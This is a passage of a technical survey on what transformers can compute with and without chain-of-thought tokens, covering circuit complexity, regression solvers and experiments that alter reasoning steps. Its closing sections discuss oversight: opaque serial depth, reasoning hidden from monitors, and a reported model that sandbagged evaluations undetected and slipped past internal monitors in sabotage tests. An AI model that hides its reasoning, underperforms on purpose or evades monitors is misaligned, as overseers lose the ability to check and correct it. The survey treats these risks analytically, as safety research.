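In the first two classes, a gate can have any number of inputs. TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰, but the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has proved that P is larger than TC⁰. Most theorists believe that P is much larger.

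*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one forward pass can only solve problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the prompt length, so a million-token prompt gets twice as many bits per number as a thousand-token one. A layer mostly computes weighted sums over tokens, and majority gates can add up many numbers in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth.

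If TC⁰ and P differ, P contains problems that no such transformer can solve in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that this limit applies only to inputs that are long enough. A large model may still solve every instance up to a given length.

### What generated tokens add

The bound no longer holds once the model reads back its own output. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that each generated token can simulate one step of a Turing machine. The tokens record how the machine's head moves along its tape and what it writes. The model adds up the moves to find the head's position, then gets the symbol there from the last token that recorded a write at that place on the tape.

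With a polynomial number of tokens, a transformer can therefore solve every problem in P. It can't solve any others, because an ordinary computer can run that many forward passes in polynomial time. The construction uses idealized attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens, and slightly modified layer normalization.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, simulate a circuit instead. Each generated token holds the output of one gate, and the model uses the token's position label to find the earlier tokens that serve as the gate's inputs. T tokens can thus simulate any circuit with T gates, however deep, and polynomially many tokens are enough to solve any problem in P/poly. This works with a constant number of bits per number, and at that precision the advantage of a chain of thought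 doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. One pass stays within AC⁰, and no AC⁰ circuit can determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. A chain of thought can, by updating the answer after each symbol.

Very short chains of thought add little computational power. With a two-token vocabulary, there are 1,048,576 possible chains of 20 tokens. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the model would have generated. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain whose length is proportional to log n does not take a transformer beyond AC⁰ or, at higher precision, TC⁰.

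This doesn't conflict with the regression results of Huang and colleagues. A number of tokens proportional to log d makes a large difference there, but each token is a whole vector. With ten coordinates at 16 bits each, 20 tokens contain 3,200 bits, so there are 2^3200 possible chains, far too many to check. Written in ordinary tokens, the same chain would be at least order d·log d tokens long.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that theorists believe are serial. In one, the model had to combine a long sequence of permutations of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing. They trained other models to output the partial results at earlier positions without reading them back, which gave them the same extra training signal as a chain of thought. The models with a chain of thought still did much better, especially when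 they had few layers, which suggests that the benefit came from feeding the results back.

### More tokens, more problems

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) makes the link between chain length and computing power more precise. It proves that for any reasonable chain length r(n) of at least n and any ε > 0, some problems need more than order r(n) tokens but no more than order r(n)^(1+ε). For example, a transformer can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof doesn't rely on unproved conjectures.

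Earlier simulations between transformers and Turing machines were so inefficient that they could separate chains of length r only from chains of length r⁹. Le and colleagues narrow the gap to r^(1+ε) by padding the input with blank symbols. If chains of length r could solve everything that chains of length r^(1+ε) can, padding would extend the equality to r^(1+2ε), then to r^(1+3ε), and eventually beyond r⁹, which contradicts the earlier result. The theorem doesn't cover chains shorter than the input or identify a practical problem that needs the extra tokens.

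Other recent work uses more realistic assumptions. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary softmax attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of thought can be as long as needed.

### What the regression results add

All these theorems describe what a transformer can represent. For one family of problems, Huang and colleagues also prove that training can find a suitable multi-step procedure, at least from a favourable start.

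Their separation between models with and without a chain of thought is much narrower, though, because it compares a single linear attention layer that generates tokens with the same layer answering immediately. In one pass, the estimate contains only the first power of the matrix S, and after k generated tokens it can contain powers up to k + 1. The result needs no conjecture about complexity classes, but it shows a limit of this layer rather than of the regression problem. A deeper model can take several steps without generating tokens, and a model that stores more than one vector can skip most of the steps.

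### Collapsing many gradient steps into a few

Let G = I − ηS and b = Xy/n. The gradient descent update is then w_{t+1} = Gw_t + ηb. Starting from zero, the estimate after k steps is

w_k = η(I + G + G² + … + G^(k−1))b.

The sum for 2k steps consists of the first k terms and the same k terms multiplied by G^k, so

w_{2k} = w_k + G^k w_k.

A model that has both w_k and the matrix G^k can therefore jump from step k to step 2k in one round, while squaring G^k to get G^(2k) for the next jump. This repeated squaring replaces k gradient steps with about log₂ k rounds.

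In the earlier two-dimensional example, S has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, the step size is 0.4 and the answer is (1, 1). G is then a diagonal matrix with entries 0.8 and 0.2:

| Round | Matrix used | Its diagonal entries | New estimate | Gradient steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 |
| 1 | G | 0.8, 0.2 | (0.36, 0.96) | 2 |
| 2 | G² | 0.64, 0.04 | (0.590, 0.998) | 4 |
| 3 | G⁴ | 0.410, 0.002 | (0.832, 1.000) | 8 |
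| 4 | G⁸ | 0.168, 0.000 | (0.972, 1.000) | 16 |
| 5 | G¹⁶ | 0.028, 0.000 | (0.999, 1.000) | 32 |

At κ = 100, cutting the error a thousandfold takes 9 rounds instead of 346 gradient steps. The iterative form of Newton's method also takes 9 rounds and leaves the same error.

In ten dimensions, each entry of a matrix product is a sum of ten products. The ten multiplications can run at the same time, and adding the results in pairs takes four more levels. Adding the old estimate takes one more, so a gradient step and a squaring round each have a depth of 6. Once G and b are available, gradient descent therefore needs 346·6 = 2,076 operations in sequence, while repeated squaring needs 9·6 = 54.

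A calculation with fewer sequential steps can require more multiplications in total. Multiplying a d × d matrix by a vector takes d² multiplications, while squaring the matrix takes d³. In ten dimensions, repeated squaring needs about 8,900 multiplications, compared with 34,600 for gradient descent. In 1,000 dimensions, repeated squaring needs about 8 billion, compared with 346 million for gradient descent.

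The hand-built model of Huang and colleagues can't use this shortcut because its estimate token has no room for a d-by-d matrix, so it needs a long chain. If the condition number and the required accuracy are fixed, the number of squaring rounds doesn't grow with the dimension. A fixed number of matrix products is within TC⁰, and Li and colleagues prove that constant-depth transformers with wide enough vectors can compute anything in TC⁰. In principle, such a transformer could solve well-conditioned regression problems of any dimension in one pass.

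### Solving linear systems in parallel

Repeated squaring takes more rounds as the condition number grows. In 1976, Laszlo Csanky published a method that solves a system of d linear equations exactly in parallel time of order (log d)², whatever its condition number. Minimising the squared error in regression means solving the linear system Sw = b, so Csanky's method applies.

It uses the fact that the inverse of S is a combination of the matrices I, S, S² and so on up to S^(d−1). The coefficients depend only on the traces of the powers of S, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For two dimensions, the formula is

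S⁻¹ = (tI − S)/D, with t = tr(S) and D = (t² − tr(S²))/2.

In the example, t = 2.5 and tr(S²) = 4.25, so D = 1 and S⁻¹ has diagonal entries 2 and 0.5. Multiplying S⁻¹ by b = (0.5, 2) gives the exact answer, (1, 1), without iteration.

For larger d, computing the powers takes about log₂ d rounds of matrix products, because multiplying the first k powers by S^k gives the next k powers at once. Computing the coefficients from the traces also takes parallel time of order (log d)². The method has little practical use because it needs far more arithmetic than standard methods and is sensitive to rounding. But it shows that solving linear systems is in NC, so regression is not inherently serial.

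A depth of (log d)² is still not constant, and one forward pass probably can't solve every linear system exactly. Take a directed graph with N nodes, and let A be the matrix with a 1 for every arrow and zeros elsewhere. The entry of A^k in row i and column j counts the routes of k arrows from i to j. In the series

(I − A/(N+1))⁻¹ = I + A/(N+1) + A²/(N+1)² + …,

an entry is therefore positive exactly when a route of some length exists. A model that could solve all linear systems exactly in one pass could also determine in this way whether one node can reach another. Merrill and Sabharwal list this as a problem that one pass can't solve under a standard conjecture.

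### Problems that seem to need many steps

P-complete problems are better candidates for inherently serial problems. A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel computation can translate every other problem in P into it. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be too, which most theorists think is unlikely.

One example is linear programming, which looks for the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Even finding out whether any such point exists is P-complete. To see why, take a circuit with known inputs and introduce one variable for each gate. For a NOT gate with input x, require z = 1 − x. For an AND gate with inputs x and y, require

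z ≥ 0, z ≤ x, z ≤ y and z ≥ x + y − 1.

If x and y are both 1, z must be 1, and if either is 0, z must be 0. The inequalities therefore force every variable to equal the output of its gate. If we also require the last variable to be 1, the inequalities have a solution exactly when the circuit outputs 1. Evaluating a circuit is the standard P-complete problem, and algorithms that solve linear programs in polynomial time have existed since 1979.

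If TC⁰ and P differ, no constant-depth transformer can solve all linear programs in one pass, but one that generates a polynomial number of tokens can. If NC and P differ, even a transformer whose number of layers grows with a power of log n cannot solve them all in one pass. These limits concern the hardest cases, and many linear programs are easy.

Merrill and Sabharwal also describe "linear equalities", the problem of finding x with Ax = b, as P-complete. Without further conditions, this is an ordinary linear system, which is in NC and so has a fast parallel solution. The P-complete version also requires that no entry of x be negative. This makes it a linear program, which probably has no fast parallel solution.

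### Methods that see only gradients

Much higher limits apply to methods that learn about a regression problem only by asking for one gradient at a time. Starting from zero, t gradients allow such a method to multiply by S at most t times. In the simplest case, the remaining error is then q(S)w*, where q is a polynomial of degree at most t with q(0) = 1. The best such polynomial is a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial. Its largest value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues is

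2ρ^t/(1 + ρ^(2t)), with ρ = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

Bringing this below ε takes about (√κ/2)·ln(2/ε) steps. For κ = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 38 steps, compared with 46 for Heavy-Ball and 346 for gradient descent, so Heavy-Ball is already close to the limit. The limit also applies to Cai and Cao's one-layer model, because that model can multiply by S only once per pass.

This is a worst case, and it requires at least 38 dimensions to have enough distinct eigenvalues. In ten dimensions, the conjugate gradient method without rounding finds the exact answer in at most ten steps.

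Randomizing the method doesn't help much. According to *On the Randomized Complexity of Minimizing a Convex Quadratic Function* (2018), randomized methods also need at least on the order of √κ gradients to reach a small fixed error. *The gradient complexity of linear regression* (Braverman, Hazan and colleagues, 2019) extended the bound to high accuracy in a fixed dimension. Reaching an error of order 1/d² can take about d gradients, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly as many as conjugate gradient needs for the exact answer.

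These bounds count gradients, not dependent operations in general. Braverman and colleagues note that methods based on matrix inversion are outside their model and can be faster when the data matrix has few zeros. A transformer that reads the examples in its prompt can also access the data directly, so the limit of order √κ·log(1/ε) applies to it only if its design restricts it to gradient steps.

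### Asking for many gradients at once

A method could also evaluate many gradients in parallel. For least squares, one round is enough. The gradient at zero is −b, and the gradient at the i-th unit vector is the i-th column of S minus b. In ten dimensions, 11 simultaneous gradients therefore determine S and b, and the method can then solve the problem without any more gradients.

Other convex functions don't allow this. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, study functions with kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. They prove that even with a polynomial number of queries in each round, the error after r rounds can be of order 1/√r, which methods with one query per round already achieve. The bound holds while r is well below n^(1/3), where n is now the number of dimensions.

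Their hard function is the maximum of r + 1 pieces, each of which depends on its own block of coordinates and a hidden pattern of plus and minus signs. A query reveals only the piece that is largest at the queried point, and the pieces are offset so that each later one stays hidden until the method has learned the previous piece's pattern. Guessing many patterns in parallel doesn't help, because a random guess at a long pattern is almost always nearly uncorrelated with it.

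Balkanski and Singer acknowledge that Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar bound in 1994, for a domain where distance is measured by the largest coordinate instead of ordinary length. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends such bounds to other ways of measuring distance. The result for functions with kinks shows that some optimization problems are serial for any method that uses only function values and gradients, but it doesn't apply to least squares, which has no kinks.

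### Counting dependent operations

There is a simple limit on the serial work that a transformer can do. Suppose it has L layers and generates k tokens before its answer. Information can return to the first layer only through a generated token, so the longest path consists of at most k + 1 stretches of L layers each, or

L(k + 1)

layer operations in sequence. With 32 layers and 1,000 generated tokens, this is 32,032.

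A layer is a rough unit of depth because it contains many smaller operations, and different designs divide them differently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures depth in arithmetic operations with at most two inputs. Adding up T numbers then has a depth of log₂ T, so a pass through L layers over T tokens, with vectors of D entries, has a depth of order L(log T + log D). For Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, the paper gives upper limits on the depth of one pass at maximum input length, from 4,490 for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. With 1,000 generated tokens, the largest model could perform up to about 11.7 million such operations in sequence.

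*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that the depth of a single pass has grown slowly in models with public weights and closely follows the number of layers. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including its flagship GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. To do much longer serial calculations, such models have to rely mainly on generating more tokens.

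However, L(k + 1) is only an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. Filler tokens, for example, don't lengthen the longest path. Even if every token depends on the one before, the extra steps may not bring the model closer to the answer. Once gradient descent has converged, further tokens repeat the same estimate. If the update is unstable, further tokens make the estimate worse.

A long chain also doesn't prove that the problem needed one. At κ = 100, a one-layer model that runs gradient descent uses hundreds of dependent layer operations, while repeated squaring would take 9 rounds. Even a short chain of ordinary tokens may be unnecessary, since a wide enough circuit can check every possible chain in parallel. The number of steps a problem requires depends on the best available method and on how much the model can store between steps, and we can't infer either from the number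 of tokens.

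## Do language models use their reasoning tokens as iterations?

A language model's chain of thought could carry out an iterative method, but it could also work through a deduction, search among candidate answers or check a guess. Three claims about iteration are easy to confuse. The first is that a model writes out numerical estimates when asked to run a solver. The second is that its internal states refine an estimate from token to token, even if no estimate appears in the text. The third and weakest is that its reasoning only resembles optimization, because the correct answer becomes more probable as the text gets longer.

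### Writing out intermediate values

In a direct test, a language model would run gradient descent in text, and researchers would compare every number it writes with the correct iterate. Some of the closest evidence comes from two other algorithms. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained the small language model Qwen-2.5-1.5B on written-out long multiplication. They also trained it to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only down or right. The standard method for the grid computes and stores the best total for each cell, using the totals of the cells above and to the left.

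When trained to answer directly, the model had trouble with three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With a chain of thought, its accuracy was almost perfect. It did about as well when the researchers removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training chains, so the numbers mattered more than the words.

They then changed single values in the chain to see whether later steps would follow. To multiply 8493 by 7, for example, the model first computes 3·7 = 21, writes 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model correctly continued with 9·7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65 and ended with 59471 instead of 59451. Later steps followed such changes less often in multiplication than in the grid problem, mostly because the model took shortcuts. When one factor was 1, for instance, it copied the other number and ignored the carry.

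In these tasks, a written value works like the estimate token in the regression models, because the next step depends on it. But the researchers had trained the model on these procedures, so the experiment does not show that a general-purpose model would use an iterative method on its own. The algorithms also finish after a fixed number of exact steps, whereas gradient descent gradually improves an approximate answer.

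An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows how little their model could calculate between two written values. In one version of the grid problem, they merged neighbouring values, so each new value took up to three comparisons and additions instead of one. Accuracy hardly changed for values of one or two digits but fell almost to zero for larger ones.

### A circuit that repeats a step

Evidence about internal states comes from mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's weights and activations to find out how it calculates its output. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, looked for the mechanism that lets a transformer repeat a step in its chain of thought. They studied tasks in which a state s_t depends on the previous state and on one new input:

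s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t).

In the parity task, the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In a harder task, F multiplies the state by the input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 11. If the state starts at 0, the inputs 3, 5 and 2 give the states 1, 6 and 2. The model reads all the inputs, then an end marker, and then writes the states one by one.

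To write s_t, the model has to find x_t among the inputs. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers can do this:

1. The attention head in the first layer looks up the position of the end marker.
2. The first feedforward network subtracts this position from the current one, which shows how many states the model has already written and which input comes next.
3. The attention head in the second layer retrieves that input.
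4. The second feedforward network combines the input with the latest state and computes the new state.

They call this mechanism an iteration head. The two attention layers only retrieve information, so they can stay the same whatever F is.

The researchers then trained two-layer models with one head per layer on sequences of up to 32 inputs. The attention patterns matched the predicted circuit and hardly varied between inputs of the same length. The circuit also transferred to a new task. After training a model to copy its inputs, they retrained only its second feedforward network on parity, and the model reached 100% accuracy.

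This is good evidence that training can produce a reusable circuit for repeating a step. However, an iteration head uses a new input at each step and stops when the inputs run out, whereas gradient descent reuses the same examples and can continue until the estimate is accurate enough. Mistakes also affect the two differently. In the parity task, one wrong state makes all later states wrong. In the multiplication task, an error lasts until the next input of 0, which resets the state to 1. The states don't gradually approach an answer in either task.

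Cabannes and colleagues suggest that large language models develop similar circuits because their training text contains many examples of multi-step reasoning, but their experiments do not test this. In the grid problem, Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the next value from the model's hidden vectors. The classifiers failed on the early layers and became accurate only from around layer 20. The model therefore seems to calculate a new value within each pass, but this doesn't show whether it uses an iteration head.

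*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) links an internal calculation to a written step in a single case. A model evaluated −(5 + 4·9) as −42 instead of −41, and the researchers suspected that it had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they amplified an internal feature associated with multiplication just before the step, the model got it right. This shows that an internal state caused an error in the text, but not that the model was refining an estimate.

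### Do pretrained models perform gradient descent?

If one forward pass of a language model performed gradient steps on the examples in its prompt, a chain of thought could plausibly continue them. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that the evidence does not support that premise. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their models specifically on regression prompts. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi argue that these results therefore support only the claim that some set of transformer weights performs gradient descent on a given task, not that models trained on ordinary text learn new tasks from their prompts in this way.

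The hand-built weights also contain far more zeros than those of a language model. At the size of LLaMA-7B (7 billion parameters), more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices would have to be zero, while the real matrices have far fewer values even close to zero. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating every hidden vector and adjusting the matrices to match removes nearly all the zeros without changing the calculation.

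The effect of example order is a stronger argument. Gradient descent on the whole set adds up the contributions of all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of a news classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied considerably. Some versions of gradient descent process examples one at a time and so depend on order, but the model was more sensitive to order than those versions too.

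They also compared in-context learning with training the model on the same examples, using four datasets and up to eight examples. The two methods differed in accuracy and in which tokens they made most probable. On news classification, training on eight examples gave 42% accuracy, and training on 512 raised it to 69%. In-context learning reached a comparable accuracy with far fewer examples.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows. If a prompt gives the French words for "cat" and "dog", no number of gradient steps on those two examples could supply the French word for "house", so the model must have learned it earlier. In the regression task, by contrast, the examples are the only source of information about w*.

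Sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set, but not an approximate gradient step inside a larger calculation. A language model also uses position information and lets each token attend only to earlier ones, so even an approximate step would depend somewhat on order. Shen and colleagues compared prompting with training either the whole model or one matrix in a middle or deep layer. They acknowledge that they could not test every part of the model that might hold an implicit estimate, and that a claim about all tasks and all models may be too strong to be a fair target.

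These replies show that pretrained models may use gradient descent, but they offer no positive evidence that the models do. The dispute is also about what happens in a single pass. A model that doesn't perform gradient descent internally could still do it by writing out the steps, as a person can on paper.

### Describing reasoning as optimization

Some papers describe language models as performing gradient descent in a much looser sense. If W_0 stands for the model's behaviour without the examples, the output of linear attention with keys k_i, values v_i and query q is

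W_0q + Σ v_i(k_i·q) = (W_0 + Σ v_i k_iᵀ)q.

The right-hand side looks like a linear model whose weights have changed from W_0 to W_0 + Σ v_i k_iᵀ. A gradient step on a linear model has the same form, with prediction errors in place of v_i and inputs in place of k_i. In 2023, Dai and colleagues used this similarity to argue that in-context learning is a kind of implicit training. But the equation holds for any keys and values, including random ones. To show that a layer performs a gradient step, researchers also have to show that the values are the errors of some loss, as von Oswald and colleagues did for regression.

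*Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly treats a question as an optimization problem and each piece of reasoning in a chain of thought as a "pseudo-gradient" update to the model's parameters. The actual parameters stay fixed, and the update describes how the model's predictions change once the new text is part of its input. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from work in which a transformer solves a numerical problem such as linear regression. *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization* (2025) builds on the same view.

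Such a description may be useful for analysing or training models, but it fits almost any successful reasoning. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 10% before the reasoning starts, 30% halfway through and 95% at the end. If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, it falls from 2.30 to 1.20 and then to 0.05. A numerical solver, a proof, a search that happens to find the right idea or a remembered solution could all produce these figures, so a falling loss doesn't show which of them occurred.

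### What models can do without written reasoning

If a model solves a problem without writing any steps, the written steps can't have been essential. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 51% when meaningless filler, such as a list of numbers, came before the answer. Models released before 2024 had shown no such benefit.

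Extra iterations cannot explain the gain of six percentage points, because filler only adds room for parallel calculation. The 45% is harder to interpret, because the model might remember similar problems or its layers might be able to carry out all the required steps. Either way, a written solution may describe a calculation that the model could have completed without it. Zhu and colleagues' small model, by contrast, needed the written values to multiply larger numbers.

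The relation between accuracy and length doesn't show whether models use their reasoning tokens as iterations either. A convergent solver becomes more accurate with more steps until it reaches its limit, but a search can also become more accurate by trying more candidates. Harder problems may also get longer answers, as in the comparison by Javanmard and colleagues.

### Changing an intermediate estimate

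A better test is to change an estimate in the middle of the chain and let the model continue. Suppose a model has to minimise ½(w − 5)² by gradient descent with a step size of 0.2. Each step replaces w with 0.8w + 1, so the first three estimates are 1, 1.8 and 2.44. Now an experimenter changes the third estimate to 7.44. The next values depend on how the model uses what it reads:

| Steps after the change | Ignores the change | Runs the solver from the new value | Carries the whole error forward |
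|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 6.95 | 7.95 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 6.56 | 8.36 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 6.25 | 8.69 |
| 20 | 4.97 | 5.03 | 9.97 |

The last column describes a fixed chain of additions, in which each step adds an amount that doesn't depend on the current total. Its final answer is wrong by about 5. The other two columns both end near 5, so distinguishing a solver from a model that ignores the altered number requires looking at the intermediate values. In a solver, the gap between the altered and original chains shrinks by the same factor at every step, here from 5 to 4, 3.2 and 2.56.

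A model that checks its work would detect that 7.44 doesn't follow from 1.8, restore 2.44 and continue as in the column for ignoring the change. A model that already has the answer might output 5 immediately.

The experimenter could add a second check by choosing a step size that makes the method diverge. With a step size of 2.5, the correct iterates are 12.5, −6.25 and 21.9. A model that follows the update has to write these estimates, even though each is further from 5 than the last. If its estimates approach 5 instead, it must be using some other method.

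### What happens when researchers alter a step

Several groups have altered steps in the reasoning of language models, mostly in word problems and logic puzzles. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with problems that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, and the table gives its results in per cent:

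| Benchmark | Accuracy on the original problems | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Carried it forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The written step hardly affected the answer on easy mathematics, but the model followed it much more often on harder tasks. When an error did not carry forward, another language model classified it as ignored or corrected. This split is uncertain, because the share classified as ignored ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the instructions given to the classifying model. Those instructions did not affect the figures for errors that carried forward.

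Jia and Mu came closest to altering an iterate when they changed a number in the model's reasoning on multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard. The error reached the answer in 64.5% of cases. Misleading statements in words did so much less often, at rates between 18.6% and 24.2% on the benchmark's three computational tasks, which include multistep arithmetic. The model thus relied heavily on written numbers in calculations it found difficult. But later steps in ordinary arithmetic don't pull a wrong intermediate value back towards the right answer, so a model that performs them all correctly will still be wrong.

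Models trained for long reasoning recover more often. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on 600 competition problems that all of them could solve. They altered the reasoning at five points, for example by adding a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a random paragraph from Wikipedia. They let each model continue eight times and counted it as robust if most of the answers were correct. Robustness was close to perfect in most cases. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in the same chain.

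After a change, the models seem to recover by checking their earlier reasoning. In unchanged reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before, often beginning with "Wait". This share rose sharply after a change and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the reasoning, the share fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding the word "Wait" after a change usually improved recovery slightly.

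The extra length doesn't fit a convergent solver well, because a solver's additional steps depend on how far a change moves its estimate. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph, which contains no new estimate, lengthened the remaining reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. Inserting a wrong mathematical step lengthened it by only 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The models apparently needed more text to return to the problem after an irrelevant passage than to correct a plausible mistake.

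Other experiments found less recovery. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), wrong intermediate calculations lowered accuracy by 18% on average, with the largest drops in smaller models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, carried a wrong number in a word problem through all later steps. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K and found that a wrong number in the second step lowered accuracy by about 15%, while one in the last of four steps lowered it by about 52%.

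Late errors would also do more damage than early ones to a solver, which has fewer steps left to reduce them, and to a model that checks its work, which has less text left in which to notice them. Von Recum and colleagues found the opposite in long reasoning chains, where early changes did slightly more damage. Whether early or late errors do more damage is therefore not a reliable sign of the method behind the reasoning.

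These experiments are consistent with models using a mixture of methods. On easy problems, models often reach the answer whatever the altered step contains, which suggests that they remember the solution or recalculate it from the question. On harder problems, smaller models tend to follow the altered step, as in a fixed chain of deductions. Reasoning models often flag the altered step and correct it. None of the experiments found an error that shrank by a constant factor per step, but they could hardly have done so, because word problems and logic puzzles have no numerical estimate that converges. A test like the one with 7.44, on a problem that has a convergent update, would provide much more direct evidence.

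### What the text reveals to an overseer

Whether models calculate in their tokens also matters for oversight. If a long calculation has to pass through text, people or monitoring software can read its intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest calculation it can perform without passing through an interpretable step. For an ordinary language model, this is the depth of one forward pass, because every pass ends in a readable token.

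Other designs allow much longer hidden calculations. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state directly from one token to the next, opaque depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its logarithm. A continuous chain of thought also greatly increases opaque depth if nobody can interpret its vectors. If a model keeps an unreadable memory between tasks, opaque depth has no limit, because any amount of earlier calculation may have produced the memory's contents.

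The definition depends on what counts as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from a given step, or examining whether training encouraged that step to resemble human language. Sheffield and colleagues turn the second approach into a rule, under which a step counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, if later changes did not add new kinds of output, and if the model doesn't use the text merely as a code for some other kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training starts, but a step still counts as readable if later reinforcement learning makes the text incomprehensible in practice.

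Even small increases in depth can reduce what an overseer sees. The 32-layer model that needed 11 passes at a condition number of 100 would write out 10 intermediate estimates. If it looped through its layers twice before each token, it would need 6 passes and write out only 5. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts were worried about OpenAI's use of looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, less because of Astra's own reasoning than because other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning is completely hidden.

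Even when a calculation has to pass through tokens, the text may be hard to understand. Zhu and colleagues used chains without words that worked about as well as the full ones, but a reader who did not know the algorithm would see only numbers and symbols. Jia and Mu point out that monitoring is a problem on both easy and hard tasks. The model's answer often doesn't depend on its written reasoning when the task is easy, so the text reveals little about how the model reached it. The text matters more on hard tasks, but the model may act on a wrong step before a monitor can intervene.

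OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors in sabotage tasks. These results come mainly from tests that included such instructions. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

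OpenAI found no evidence of steganography, in which a model hides one line of reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with the argument from serial depth. A model can complete a short calculation within a few passes and write something unrelated, but for a long calculation it has to leave intermediate results somewhere in the text, although a reader might not recognise them.

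OpenAI therefore also calls for auditing methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. Internal measurements are one possibility. Jia and Mu trained classifiers on Gemma's hidden vectors to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow an altered step, and the classifiers were right about 75% of the time. Controlling the behaviour was much harder. Pushing the hidden vectors along a single direction did not change it in any setting they tried, and a combination of eight directions changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the error.
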